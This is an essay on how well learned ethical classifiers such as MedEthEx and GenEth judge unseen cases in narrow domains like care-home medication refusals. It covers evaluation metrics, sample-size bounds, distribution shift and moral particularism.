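# How well learned ethical classifiers judge unseen cases in narrow domains

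## What a learned ethical classifier is and what makes a case new

A learned ethical classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable, or to pick the better of two actions. Its designers collect cases, give each a verdict, and run a learning procedure to find a pattern that reproduces those verdicts. The program then applies the pattern to cases outside the collection. Such programs belong to machine ethics, the field that tries to build moral considerations into machines' decisions. Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, divide the field's methods into top-down ones, which start from stated rules or theories, bottom-up ones, which start from examples, and hybrids. Learned ethical classifiers are bottom-up, and their examples usually come from experts or public surveys.

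The approach looks most promising in a narrow domain, meaning a kind of situation with few possible actions and few morally relevant considerations. There, a modest number of examples might cover most of what can happen. Whether they do depends on what counts as a new case and what counts as a correct judgment.

### A robot and a refused tablet

A robot that brings medicines to care home residents has to respond when a resident refuses her tablet. It can accept the refusal, recording it and telling her doctor only if she agrees. Or it can report the refusal, alerting the doctor whether or not she agrees. Accepting respects her say over her own treatment, while reporting protects her health.

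The example is invented, but *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (Ramanayake and Nallur, 2024) describes a similar one, a simulated robot that reminds an elderly resident to take medicine. If the resident acknowledges the reminder but does not take the dose, the robot can report to an off-site care worker, log the incident, or remind the resident again. Its choice depends on fixed rules, adjustable settings, and a store of cases that an elder-care practitioner with over ten years' experience had assessed.

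The care-home robot receives a refusal as a list of features, which are measured properties of the situation. Suppose there are four: the harm likely from missing the dose (0 to 3), the number of doses missed in a row, whether the resident has seemed confused this week (0 or 1), and whether she gave a reason (0 or 1). A lucid resident who skips one vitamin tablet and explains why is represented as (0, 1, 0, 1). The label is the verdict that goes with the list, here "accept" or "report". *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014), a program that works out ethical principles in dialogue with ethicists, uses the same kind of representation, with integers for how far an action involves harm, benefit or respect for autonomy. A classifier built on a language model takes a written description instead, and its features are whatever the model picks up from the wording.

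Suppose the designers have 120 labeled past refusals. They train the classifier on 100 of them, the training set, and hold back the other 20 as a test set. A high score on the training set is little evidence that the classifier can judge new cases, since a program that merely stored the 100 cases would get every one right. Only the test set can show whether what the classifier learned also applies to cases it has not seen.

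### What "correct" means

In all such tests, a verdict is correct if it agrees with a reference judgement. For the robot, the reference could be professional guidance. *Case scenarios for managing medicines in care homes* (2014), from NICE, the body that issues health and care guidance in England, includes a resident who becomes increasingly confused and starts to refuse medicines. Staff should respect the refusal unless they have reason to suspect that the resident lacks capacity, the ability to make a valid and informed decision, in which case they should notify the prescriber. In its guideline for care homes, NICE also requires prescribers to start by assuming that residents have capacity. This guidance is a firmer basis for labels than a labeller's own opinion, but somebody must still decide in each case whether there was reason for suspicion, and two nurses might disagree.

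The reference labels can also be wrong. ETHICS is a widely used set of short moral scenarios labelled by crowdworkers. In *Is ETHICS about ethics?*, Hancox-Li and Blili-Hamelin (2024), both trained as academic philosophers, relabelled 100 randomly chosen items from each of three of its categories. In the utilitarianism category, where the task is to say which of two scenarios is more pleasant, they disagreed with the crowd's label on 19% of the pairs. If their labels are right, a classifier that matched every crowd label would be wrong on about a fifth of these pairs. They also judged that 17% of the utilitarianism items, and 8% of those about duties, needed more context before anyone could answer. Their own labels could be wrong too, and philosophers have little special authority on which scenario is more pleasant.

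Judges can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) collected fresh human labels for 500 ETHICS items and used the majority label "as a pragmatic comparison point, not as moral ground truth". Three leading commercial models of 2025 matched it on 88 to 89% of items, but they often cited different principles from the people. For everyday wrongs, the overlap in cited principles, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.35 between a person and a model and only 0.42 between two people. The gap is real, but people were not very close to one another either. This matters for new cases because two judges who agree for different reasons may disagree when the situation changes.

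LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, raise a more basic objection. Scoring a program on ethics assumes that there are moral facts and that we can know them, and philosophers dispute both. If there are no such facts, they argue, there is nothing to score against. The objection seems to me to apply to scores that claim to measure morality itself, but it has much less force against the claim that a robot applies a care home's guidance as a competent nurse would.

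The objection applies to scores offered as measures of morality itself. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) avoids it by treating the ETHICS labels as an "operational normative reference" rather than as objective moral truth. Anderson and Anderson instead use cases on which ethicists agree, and hold that machines should not make decisions where ethicists genuinely disagree.

### Three grades of novelty

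The mildest kind of new case is a new draw from the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of cases from which the designers took their examples. For instance, after the robot starts work, another lucid resident refuses a mild painkiller. The exact combination of features may be new, but residents of the home have made similar refusals all year.

A nearby case that differs in a morally relevant way can be much harder. If the same resident refuses the same tablet with the same polite "no, thank you", but over the past week she has lost track of where she is, that one change moves the right verdict from "accept" to "report". Researchers call two such cases a contrast pair. In NICE's scenario, the doctor then finds that a treatable urinary infection is causing the confusion, and the refused medicine is not critical. If the prescriber agrees, it may be possible to put off the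 decision until the resident can make it herself. If the designers had left confusion off the feature list, the classifier could receive identical inputs for the lucid and the confused resident, and no amount of extra training would enable it to judge both correctly.

A case is most novel when it comes from another domain. For example, a resident who has fallen asks the robot not to tell her daughter. Missed doses are irrelevant here. The decision depends on confidentiality and the seriousness of the fall, and the training set covers neither. A classifier with only two possible outputs will still produce one of them.

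The AI researcher François Chollet calls success at the mildest grade of novelty "local generalization". *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines it as the ability to handle "new points from a known distribution" within one task or a well-scoped set of tasks, given a sufficiently dense sampling of examples. An image classifier trained on many labelled pictures of cats and dogs generalises locally if it can tell unseen cats from unseen dogs. Chollet's "broad generalization" extends to situations the system's creators could not have foreseen, and "extreme generalization" to entirely new tasks.

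An ethical classifier generalises locally when it correctly judges unseen cases of the same kind as its training cases. It transfers when it correctly judges cases from a different source or domain. Transfer is a weaker requirement than Chollet's broad generalisation, which includes handling situations the system's makers did not foresee. A classifier trained on one care home's records has transferred if it works on a second home's records, even if its makers foresaw every situation in them.

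The condition about dense sampling matters most for small training sets. If five of a hundred refusals involve confusion, the set samples lucid residents well but confused ones hardly at all. Where the altered case falls on the scale therefore depends on the training set. Judging it correctly is local generalisation if the set includes plenty of confused residents, but the case lies outside the training data if there are none. Chollet also separates what is new to the system from what is new to both the system and its developer. A designer who has read the NICE scenario and adds a feature for confusion has prepared for the altered case before training begins. Part of the credit for a good score then belongs to the designer, and the score is a poor guide to cases the designer did not think of.

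Domains also lack sharp boundaries. In *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of work on language-processing programs, Hupkes and colleagues (2022) acknowledge that "domain" has no precise definition. They use it broadly for collections of text that differ in topic or style, and treat a change of time period as a related matter. A second care home nearby might count as the same domain or a different one, so a claim of transfer means little without a description of what changed.

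### Different cases or different verdicts

A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a classifier learned from and those it meets in use. It comes in two basic forms, which call for different remedies. Write x for a case and y for its verdict. The probability of meeting the two together splits into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

The factor p(x) describes how often each case occurs, and p(y | x) describes which verdict is right for a given case. If p(x) changes and p(y | x) does not, this is a covariate shift. For example, the home might move its robot to a dementia ward, where confused residents are common but the right response to any particular refusal would stay the same. If p(y | x) changes, the same case deserves a different verdict. The home might adopt a policy that every refused dose of a heart medicine be reported to the prescriber. Hupkes and colleagues call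 this "label shift" (others call it "concept shift"), and they call a change in both factors "full shift".

The old labels remain true after a covariate shift, so the classifier mainly needs examples from the ward. A concept shift makes some of the old labels false, and the better the classifier learned those labels, the more reliably it gets the affected cases wrong. Hupkes and colleagues point out that if the same example has contradictory labels in training and in testing, it is unclear what would count as good generalisation. They suggest, as one remedy, adding an indicator of the setting to the input. If the robot has a feature for the policy in force, the two heart-medicine cases have different inputs, and the problem becomes a covariate shift or disappears.

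Ethical classifiers are likely to face both forms of shift. Ramanayake and Nallur made their robot adjustable because ethical expectations vary from place to place. Measuring the two forms separately is difficult because two settings may share few identical cases on which to compare verdicts. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) addresses this with optimal transport, a mathematical method of matching one distribution to another while keeping the total distance between matched points small. The paper uses it to pair cases from the old setting with cases from the new, then compares how the labels are distributed within the pairs.

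### Why accuracy can mislead

Take "report" as the positive label. A true positive (TP) is a refusal that needed reporting and that the robot reported; a false negative (FN) is one that it wrongly accepted. A false positive (FP) is a needless report, and a true negative (TN) is a refusal rightly accepted. The usual measures follow from these four counts:

- Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct: (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).
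- Precision, the share of reports that were needed: TP / (TP + FP).
- Recall, the share of needed reports that the robot made: TP / (TP + FN).
- The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four counts: (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)). It runs from −1, when every verdict is wrong, to +1, when every verdict is right, and coin-tossing has an expected value of 0.

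Suppose 95 of 100 test refusals should be accepted and the other 5 reported. The table compares a robot that accepts everything with one that has learned something.

| | Accepts everything | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 0 | 4 |
| False negatives | 5 | 1 |
| False positives | 0 | 6 |
| True negatives | 95 | 89 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 93% |
| Precision | undefined | 40% |
| Recall | 0% | 80% |
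| MCC | 0 by convention | 0.54 |

The robot that never reports anyone has the higher accuracy. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, recommend the MCC because, unlike accuracy, it is high only when a classifier does well on both labels. The formula gives zero divided by zero for the robot that accepts everything, but they show by a limiting argument that 0 is the sensible value.

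The coefficient has a limitation in ethical work because it treats the two labels symmetrically. Overlooking a confused resident is probably worse than bothering a doctor, so recall should be checked separately. Precision depends on the mix of cases where the robot works. If the trained classifier were moved to a ward where half of all refusals need reporting, and its error rate on each label stayed the same, its precision would rise from 40% to about 93%.

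### How little twenty cases prove

A perfect score on the 20 held-back refusals would rule out only error rates above roughly 14%, at 95% confidence. If the classifier's true error rate is e and the cases are independent, the chance that it judges all 20 correctly is (1 − e)^20. With an error rate of 14%, or about one case in seven, that chance is 0.86^20, or about 5%.

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, give the general formula for the upper limit on the true rate of harm when no patient in a small drug trial is harmed. The limit is 1 − α^(1/n), where n is the number of cases and α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. They warn against inferring from such a trial that a treatment is harmless. For a classifier, the same formula gives an upper limit of 5% on the error rate after 59 cases without an error, and 1% after 299.

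The error bar that researchers most often report with a score hides the problem. It relies on the central limit theorem, an approximation for large samples, and its width depends on p(1 − p), where p is the observed accuracy. When every answer is right, p is 1 and the error bar has zero width. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked such intervals on simulated tests. Even with 100 questions, intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. They recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian one. For 20 correct answers out of 20, both give a lower bound of about 84%, slightly below the 86% implied above because they are two-sided.

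All of this assumes that the cases are independent. If the 20 refusals come from four residents who each refused five times, the test gives far less information than 20 independent refusals would, and Bowyer and colleagues show that the standard correction for such clusters also fails on small samples. The 14% limit applies only to new cases from the same distribution as the test, not to altered cases or another domain. Ramanayake and Nallur caution that passing every laboratory test does not guarantee accurate performance in new, real situations. Even within the same distribution, if 5% of refusals need reporting, a random test of 20 has a 36% chance of containing none of them, and a robot that accepts every refusal would then get a perfect score.

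## Rules learned from a few cases described by fixed features

*An Approach to Computing Ethics* (Anderson, Anderson and Armen, 2006) describes MedEthEx, an early learned ethical classifier that advises health workers when a patient refuses a recommended treatment. The care-home robot faces a similar question. MedEthEx learned a rule from four training cases, and its designers report that the rule covered the other 14 cases that could arise. The domain contains only 18 cases, so anyone can check by hand where each verdict comes from.

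### The dilemma and the scores

When a competent adult refuses treatment, the health worker can accept the refusal as final or try again to change the patient's mind. Pressing her after she has decided intrudes on her autonomy, but her refusal may rest on a false rumour or a passing fear, and accepting it could then leave her much worse off. Anderson and colleagues call a decision fully autonomous only if the patient understands her situation and what she would forgo, and is sufficiently free of outside constraints, such as lack of money, and of inner ones, such as pain or irrational fears. A competent patient can therefore make a decision that is not fully autonomous.

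MedEthEx is based on the philosopher W. D. Ross's theory that we have several prima facie duties, each binding unless a stronger duty overrides it. Ross offered no procedure beyond intuition for resolving conflicts between these duties, and MedEthEx was an attempt to learn one from examples. It uses three duties from medical ethics: nonmaleficence (avoiding harm), beneficence (doing good) and respect for autonomy.

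Each action gets a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for maximal satisfaction. On nonmaleficence, trying again scores 0 if the treatment would prevent no harm, +1 if it would prevent some harm and +2 if it would prevent severe harm. Accepting the refusal scores the negative of that number. Beneficence is scored the same way, based on how much the treatment would improve the patient's quality of life. On autonomy, trying again always scores −1, while accepting scores +2 if the refusal is fully autonomous and +1 if it is not. Combining the three levels of harm, three of benefit and two of autonomy gives 18 cases.

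### The four training cases

In the first training case, a patient with a life-threatening infection refuses, because of long-standing religious beliefs, an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure it. The worker should accept the decision because it is fully autonomous, although the patient will probably die. In the second, a patient has a virus that must run its course and refuses a medicine because of false rumours that it is unsafe. The worker should accept this refusal too, because the medicine would only ease some symptoms and so little is at stake.

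The third patient has incurable cancer and refuses chemotherapy that would give him a few more, relatively pain-free months. He has convinced himself, against clear evidence, that he has no cancer. The worker should try again. The fourth has a large noncancerous growth on his face that has damaged his career and social life, but he refuses simple, safe surgery to remove it. His doctor believes he is refusing because of depression, and should also try again.

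For each duty, the program works with the better action's score minus the worse action's, so a positive difference means that the duty favours the better action. The scores and differences below are in the order nonmaleficence, beneficence, autonomy.

| Case | Try again | Accept | Better action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Antibiotic | +2, +2, −1 | −2, −2, +2 | Accept | −4, −4, +3 |
| 2. Virus | 0, +1, −1 | 0, −1, +1 | Accept | 0, −2, +2 |
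| 3. Chemotherapy | +1, +1, −1 | −1, −1, +1 | Try again | +2, +2, −2 |
| 4. Surgery | 0, +2, −1 | 0, −2, +1 | Try again | 0, +4, −2 |

Each row is a positive example of the relation "supersedes", which holds when one action is ethically preferable to another. Swapping the two actions reverses every sign and gives a negative example, so four cases provide eight examples.

### From cases to clauses

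MedEthEx learns by inductive logic programming (ILP). *XAI-LAW* (2026), which applies ILP to legal decisions, describes the goal of ILP as finding rules that explain given examples in the context of background knowledge. The rules must cover every positive example (completeness) and no negative example (consistency).

In MedEthEx a rule is a list of clauses, and one action supersedes another if any clause holds. A clause sets a minimum for each of the three differences. The lowest possible minimum is −4, which excludes nothing. One can reconstruct all four clauses by starting with every minimum at −4 and raising only the ones needed to exclude the negative examples.

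The clause for the chemotherapy case, which has differences (+2, +2, −2), must exclude the four negative examples: (+4, +4, −3), (0, +2, −2), (−2, −2, +2) and (0, −4, +2). The first has the highest possible differences on harm and benefit, so only a minimum on autonomy can exclude it, and −2 is enough. The second, the virus case with its actions swapped, differs from the chemotherapy case only on harm, so the minimum for harm must be above 0. Setting it at 1 also excludes the last two negative examples. The minimum for benefit stays at −4 because excluding the negative examples doesn't require raising it.

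The same steps yield the other clauses. Leaving out minimums of −4, the learned rule is that one action supersedes another if at least one of these holds:

1. The autonomy difference is at least 3.
2. The harm difference is at least −1, the benefit difference at least −3 and the autonomy difference at least −1.
3. The harm difference is at least 1 and the autonomy difference at least −2.
4. The benefit difference is at least 3 and the autonomy difference at least −2.

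Under the learned rule, the worker should accept every fully autonomous refusal. If a refusal is not fully autonomous, she should try again whenever accepting it would lead to any harm or to a severe loss of benefit.

### All 18 cases

The table applies the clauses to the whole domain. Numbers in brackets show which clause decides an unseen case.

| Harm | Lost benefit | Fully autonomous refusal | Not fully autonomous |
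|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Accept (1) | Accept (2) |
| None | Some | Accept (1) | Accept: training case 2 |
| None | Significant | Accept (1) | Try again: training case 4 |
| Some | None | Accept (1) | Try again (3) |
| Some | Some | Accept (1) | Try again: training case 3 |
| Some | Significant | Accept (1) | Try again (3, also 4) |
| Severe | None | Accept (1) | Try again (3) |
| Severe | Some | Accept (1) | Try again (3) |
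| Severe | Significant | Accept: training case 1 | Try again (3, also 4) |

Clause 1 decides eight of the 14 unseen cases, clause 2 decides one and clause 3 decides five, so clause 4 is needed only for its own training case.

Twelve of the 14 verdicts on unseen cases require very little learning. They need only what Anderson and colleagues call a "commonsense inference": if an action is right in one case, and every duty favours it at least as strongly in a second case, it should be right there too. The antibiotic case has the most harm and the most lost benefit of the nine fully autonomous refusals, so if the worker should accept that refusal, she should accept the other eight. The virus case likewise settles the case with no harm and no lost benefit, and the chemotherapy case settles the three with at least as much harm and benefit at stake.

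The two remaining cases are refusals that are not fully autonomous. One would lead to some harm and the other to severe harm, both with no lost benefit. No training case involves harm without lost benefit. MedEthEx decides both by clause 3, which applies only because it has no minimum for benefit.

### Another rule that fits the same four cases

A rule invented for comparison, which does not appear in the 2006 article, is to accept every fully autonomous refusal. If a refusal is not fully autonomous, the rule is to try again when the harm and benefit differences in favour of trying again total at least 4.

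This rule fits the training cases as well as MedEthEx's does. The total is 2 for the virus case, so the worker accepts the refusal, and 4 for both chemotherapy and surgery, so she tries again. The two rules also agree on 13 of the 14 unseen cases. They disagree on a refusal that is not fully autonomous and involves some harm but no lost benefit, where the total is 2. Suppose a patient believes a false rumour and refuses a cream that would prevent a mild rash and do nothing else for her. MedEthEx's rule gives "try again" and the rival rule gives "accept". Both answers are defensible, since a second conversation is a small intrusion and a mild rash is a small harm.

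A rule that counts benefit double and sets the threshold at 6 also fits the four training cases. Under this rule, the worker accepts both of the undecided refusals, even though one leads to severe harm and few ethicists would endorse accepting it.

The program's advice in the two undecided cases depends on a preference built into its learning method. Anderson and colleagues state that their implementation is biased "toward constraining the fewest number of duty differentials". A version that put minimums on as many differences as possible would have required some lost benefit in clause 3. Neither action would then have superseded the other in those two cases, and the program would have given no advice. Every learner needs some preference among rules, because a finite set of examples always fits more than one. But this preference is for shorter clauses, which has no evident connection with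 what patients are owed.

The preference also affects the article's main philosophical conclusion. Anderson and colleagues say the learned principle supports Ross's view that avoiding harm should carry more weight than doing good, since any harm justifies a second attempt but a loss of benefit does so only if it is severe. The four cases do not show this, because the rival rule fits all of them and treats harm and benefit exactly alike. The asymmetry appears only when one compares the virus case, where only some benefit is at stake, with the unseen case where only some harm is at stake, and MedEthEx's verdict on the unseen case comes from the preference. Ross may well be right, and the article counts the rule's verdicts on all 14 unseen cases as correct. It takes the correct verdicts from the bioethicists Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the project's own ethicist, and it describes no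 check by outsiders.

### How many examples would be enough

Learning theory gives a way to calculate how many examples are enough when nobody has picked them for their usefulness. Let H be the set of rules that the learner might adopt, and |H| their number. Suppose that one of them is correct and that the examples are independent draws from the cases the program will later meet. A rule with an error rate above ε fits m such examples with a probability of at most (1 − ε)^m, the same calculation as for a classifier that passes a 20-case test. Adding up this probability over every rule in H limits the chance that any bad rule survives. To keep that chance below δ, it is enough that

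m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln |H| + ln(1/δ))

If we assume nothing about morality, any way of assigning one of two verdicts to each of the 18 cases might be right, which gives 2^18, or 262,144, possibilities. For an error rate of at most 10% with 95% confidence, ε is 0.1 and δ is 0.05, so the formula gives 10 × (12.48 + 3.00), or about 155 independent examples.

That is more than eight times the number of cases in the domain, because random draws often repeat cases. Under these conditions the program cannot generalise at all, so it needs to see nearly every case. After any four distinct cases, 16,384 assignments still fit, and exactly half of them give "accept" on each unseen case.

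Under the commonsense inference that more harm, more lost benefit or less autonomy can never turn "try again" into "accept", only 175 of the 262,144 assignments remain possible, and the bound falls to about 82 examples. MedEthEx's four cases reduce the 175 assignments to three, which differ only on the two undecided refusals.

Four examples could teach the program so much because they were very unlike a random sample. Only the antibiotic case can show that even the most harmful refusal should be accepted if it is fully autonomous, and a random four of the 18 cases would include it just 22% of the time. The other three lie close to the border between accepting a refusal and trying again, and whoever picked them probably had a good idea of where that border was. Choosing examples this way is sensible for teaching a program, but it gives no reason to think that the first four refusals in a hospital's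 records would have taught it as much.

### GenEth and the feature list

MedEthEx began with a fixed list of duties and a fixed scale for each. Its successor, GenEth, develops both through dialogue with an ethicist. It learns in the way just described, starting with a rule that covers everything and raising the rule's minimums until it covers no negative examples.

In an early account of GenEth, Anderson and Anderson use a single duty to explain why the program's verdicts on new cases can only be provisional. Suppose the difference between two actions on that duty can run from −2 to +2, and the one training case has a difference of +2. Its mirror image, at −2, is the negative example. GenEth excludes this example by raising the rule's minimum difference from −2 to −1. The resulting rule correctly covers a new case with a difference of +1, but it also covers one with a difference of 0, where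 neither action is better. GenEth can raise the minimum to +1 only if it is given a further example.

The same account applies GenEth to medication reminders, where a patient refuses a dose and the reminder system must decide whether to notify an overseer. The ethicist first enters a case in which missing the dose would harm the patient, and the right action is to notify. GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm. In the second case the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the right action is not to notify. With benefit as the only feature, notifying looks better, so GenEth prompts the ethicist for a feature that favours not notifying. The ethicist adds respect for autonomy.

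In the third case, the patient gains a considerable benefit, the disappearance of debilitating symptoms, and the right action is to notify the overseer. The case has the same scores as the second on the existing scale but the opposite verdict, so GenEth reports a contradiction. The ethicist resolves it by widening the scale for benefit from one step to two. The fourth case repeats the second, except that the patient does not respond at all. The overseer should be told, so the verdict again differs from the second case's even though the scores match. Widening a scale would not help here, so the ethicist adds a new feature, interaction.

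This procedure partly solves the problem with the care-home robot, whose feature list left out the patient's confusion. If an ethicist enters a lucid resident and a confused one with the same scores but opposite verdicts, GenEth detects the contradiction and prompts the ethicist to say what distinguishes them. But if nobody enters a case with a confused resident, no contradiction appears and the list stays incomplete.

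New cases can also make the learned clauses conflict. For assisted driving, Anderson and Anderson trained GenEth on six cases about whether a car's automated control should take over from the driver. One learned clause makes an action preferable if it does better at keeping the car in its lane, whatever else is true. Another makes an action preferable if it does better at avoiding a collision. Suppose a driver swerves out of her lane to miss a child, while the automated control would stay in the lane and hit him. By the first clause the system should take over, and by the second it should not, so the principle ranks each action above the other. None of the six training cases is like this. The Andersons acknowledge that a principle drawn from so few cases does not cover everything an assisted driving system might do, and they expect more cases to refine it.

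### The Ethical Turing Test

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth's principles with an "Ethical Turing Test", which compares a program's choices with those of ethicists facing the same dilemmas. Five ethicists, including the project's own, answered 28 multiple-choice questions about medication reminders, refused treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. They agreed with the program in 123 of 140 answers (88%).

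That figure is weaker evidence about new cases than it looks, because 17 of the 28 questions (about 60%) were training cases, which GenEth's method guarantees it will judge as the project's ethicist did. The other 11 questions were new and produced 55 answers. The Andersons plot each disagreement on a chart but don't give a total for the new questions. Agreement on new cases could therefore be anywhere from 69%, if all 17 disagreements were on new questions, to 100%, if none were.

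The project's ethicist agreed with the program on every question, including the new ones. As the Andersons remark, the agreement on new questions is reassuring, but the ethicist helped to teach the program and so is not an independent judge of it. The other four agreed with the program in 95 of 112 answers, or 85%. At worst, all 17 of their disagreements were on the new questions, which would put their agreement on those at 27 of 44 answers, or 61%.

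GenEth scores higher when judged against the majority view of the five. The majority agreed with it on all 28 questions, including the 11 new ones. But by the formula for a test without errors, 11 correct verdicts rule out only error rates above about 24%, and even that assumes the questions were a random sample of the cases the system would meet.

The ethicists disagreed with the program most often about refused treatment, the dilemma MedEthEx handles. The Andersons reply that a machine is less likely to act on its own in such a sensitive area, and that agreement was clearer in the other three domains, which suit autonomous systems better. This is a fair point about where to use such programs, but independent ethicists were still least inclined to accept the results in the domain where four cases had seemed to be enough.

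### Robots and newer rule learners

The Andersons later applied their principles to robots. *Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes a prototype on a Nao, a small humanoid robot, which they believe was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle. They also imagine a more capable successor, EthEl, working in an assisted living facility. In their example, a resident deep in conversation puts off a medicine that would make him more comfortable, and EthEl accepts the delay. Later, he ignores a second reminder when he will soon be in much pain without the medicine, and EthEl tells a nurse. Each time, the robot uses the learned rule to rank all its possible actions and takes the highest-ranked one.

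Sorting actions with a learned rule is more demanding than using it to answer a single question about a refusal, because sorting works properly only if the rule never ranks each of two actions above the other. The swerving driver shows that a learned rule can produce this contradiction. Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2018), in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*, implemented the approach in a simulated and a physical robot for the care of older people. The working robot is good evidence that a machine can apply such a principle while it works, but whether the principle is right about a new resident depends on the cases it was learned from.

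The original project now appears fairly inactive. Its website, Machine Ethics, groups its publications by period, and the latest group starts in 2022. Rule-learning methods have continued to develop, and some of the newer ones would suit small training sets of ethical cases.

*Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the FOLD family of algorithms, which learn default rules with exceptions. Given an example of a flying bird, a FOLD program first learns that birds fly, and can later add exceptions for birds that do not. Much professional guidance has this form, such as NICE's default of respecting a resident's refusal unless the resident's capacity is in doubt. The paper reports that FOLD programs learn from small datasets with accuracy comparable to deep learning, and can justify every conclusion. This claim is about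 FOLD programs in general, so their performance with a small ethical training set would still need to be tested.

*A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) presents the Neural Rule Inducer, a model trained in advance to find rules. Given labelled examples from a new domain, each a list of true-or-false features, it computes statistics for the features and produces a rule without retraining. The rule has the same form as GenEth's, a set of alternative clauses that should cover all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. The Neural Rule Inducer still has to choose among rules that fit the examples equally well. MedEthEx's programmers explicitly specified a bias towards few constraints, whereas the Neural Rule Inducer presumably learns its bias from its training problems, and the reasons for its choice are probably harder to inspect.

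### The moral work in the scores

The main objection to this approach is that people make most of the moral judgments before the program starts. MedEthEx receives only three pairs of numbers, and somebody has already set them by deciding how bad the harm would be, how much the patient would lose and whether the refusal is fully autonomous.

The autonomy score shows how much can depend on such a decision. In the antibiotic case, the patient refuses on religious grounds, and Anderson and colleagues count the decision as fully autonomous. They also say that irrational values that are likely to change over time make a decision less than fully autonomous. Someone has to judge that long-standing religious beliefs are not such values, and many doctors and philosophers would dispute this for particular patients. If the score dropped by one point, the verdict would change from "accept" to "try again".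 The same is true for seven of the nine combinations of harm and lost benefit, all except the two mildest. If two nurses disagreed about autonomy in one refusal out of ten, and refusals were spread evenly over the nine combinations, the rule would give them opposite advice in about 8% of cases, even if both thought the rule was perfect.

Even the need for a learner more expressive than fixed weights depends on how the duties are scored. The Andersons chose ILP partly because they argue that no fixed weights for the duties can reproduce the right verdicts, which is true on their scale. For the antibiotic case, 3 units of autonomy must outweigh 4 of harm and 4 of benefit together. For the chemotherapy case, 2 units of harm and 2 of benefit must together outweigh 2 of autonomy, so 4 and 4 must outweigh 4 of autonomy. No positive weights can satisfy both. But if accepting a fully autonomous refusal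 scored +6 instead of +2, weights of 1.1 for harm, 0.6 for benefit and 1 for autonomy would reproduce all 18 of MedEthEx's verdicts.

The Andersons have several replies. MedEthEx users answer questions drawn from ethicists' knowledge, and the program converts the answers into scores, so a nurse does not have to pick numbers unaided. GenEth starts without any features and identifies which ones matter as cases contradict one another. Anderson and Anderson also argue that some things that seem to be missing, such as time and probability, are not features themselves but affect the values of features. On this view, other parts of the system should estimate those values, while the principle captures how the duties relate to one another.

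The Nao robot shows how such an estimate might work. According to Anderson and Anderson, an overseer enters when a medicine is due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, and how many hours that harm would take to occur, along with similar figures for the benefit. The robot uses these figures to calculate how the scores change over time, so it can accept a delay at noon and refuse one at three o'clock without anyone rescoring the case.

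Relying on supplied feature scores seems reasonable for medication reminders, because a doctor can say how dangerous a missed dose is and how soon, and a clock can track the time. It is much less convincing for refused treatment, where the most important score depends on why the patient refused. The interface can include a question about whether the patient understands the consequences, but the nurse has to make the moral judgement in question to answer it. GenEth's dialogue helps identify the features, but the ethicist must still say how strongly each is present in every case.

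The learned rule still has some value despite this objection. Ross left the balancing of duties to intuition, while an explicit rule at least lets a critic find the exact case where it goes wrong, as with the cream and the mild rash. But the objection does change what counts as a new case, because a new combination of scores is a much easier test than a new patient, whom someone must first describe in scores. The Ethical Turing Test came closer to the harder test, since the ethicists read short descriptions of situations instead of numbers. After seeing the results, the Andersons suggested that agreement could improve if the questions reflected the relevant ethical features "more pointedly". That rewording would probably raise the score by telling the ethicists which features to look at.

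## Similarity between cases and features whose weight depends on context

MedEthEx's learned rule assumes that each duty always counts in the same direction. For example, greater harm is always a stronger reason to try again, whatever else is true of the patient. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy denies that moral considerations are this consistent across cases. If he is right, a classifier needs another way to use old cases to judge new ones. One option is to rely on similarity and give a new case the verdict of the old cases it most resembles, without using any principle.

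### Dancy's particularism

Dancy's position, moral particularism, can be set out in four steps:

1. The features of a particular case make an act right or wrong.
2. A feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all.
3. So no list that gives each feature a fixed weight, or even a fixed direction, yields the right verdict in every new case.
4. So good moral judgment does not need principles.

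Most of the dispute is about the second step. In *Jonathan Dancy's particularism*, Levine recounts two of Dancy's examples. Returning a borrowed item is usually good, but not if you learn the lender stole it. Telling the truth is usually good, but not to a Gestapo agent, even if he only asks the time. Dancy still thinks such cases have right answers.

The obvious reply is to write the exception into the principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* considers one such principle, that killing is wrong except in self-defence. Particularists answer that even when such a principle gives the right verdict, the features of the case make the verdict right. For someone building a classifier, the number of exceptions matters more.

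Suppose a classifier scores an act by adding up one weight for each feature present. An exception requires another weight for a combination of features, such as "returning the item" together with "the lender stole it". With 14 yes-or-no features, there are 14 single weights, 91 possible pairs, and 16,384 combinations of any size, including the empty one. A few dozen examples might determine the single weights fairly well, but they could not determine independent weights for thousands of combinations. A small training set therefore becomes less informative about new cases as the features' weights depend more on which other features are present.

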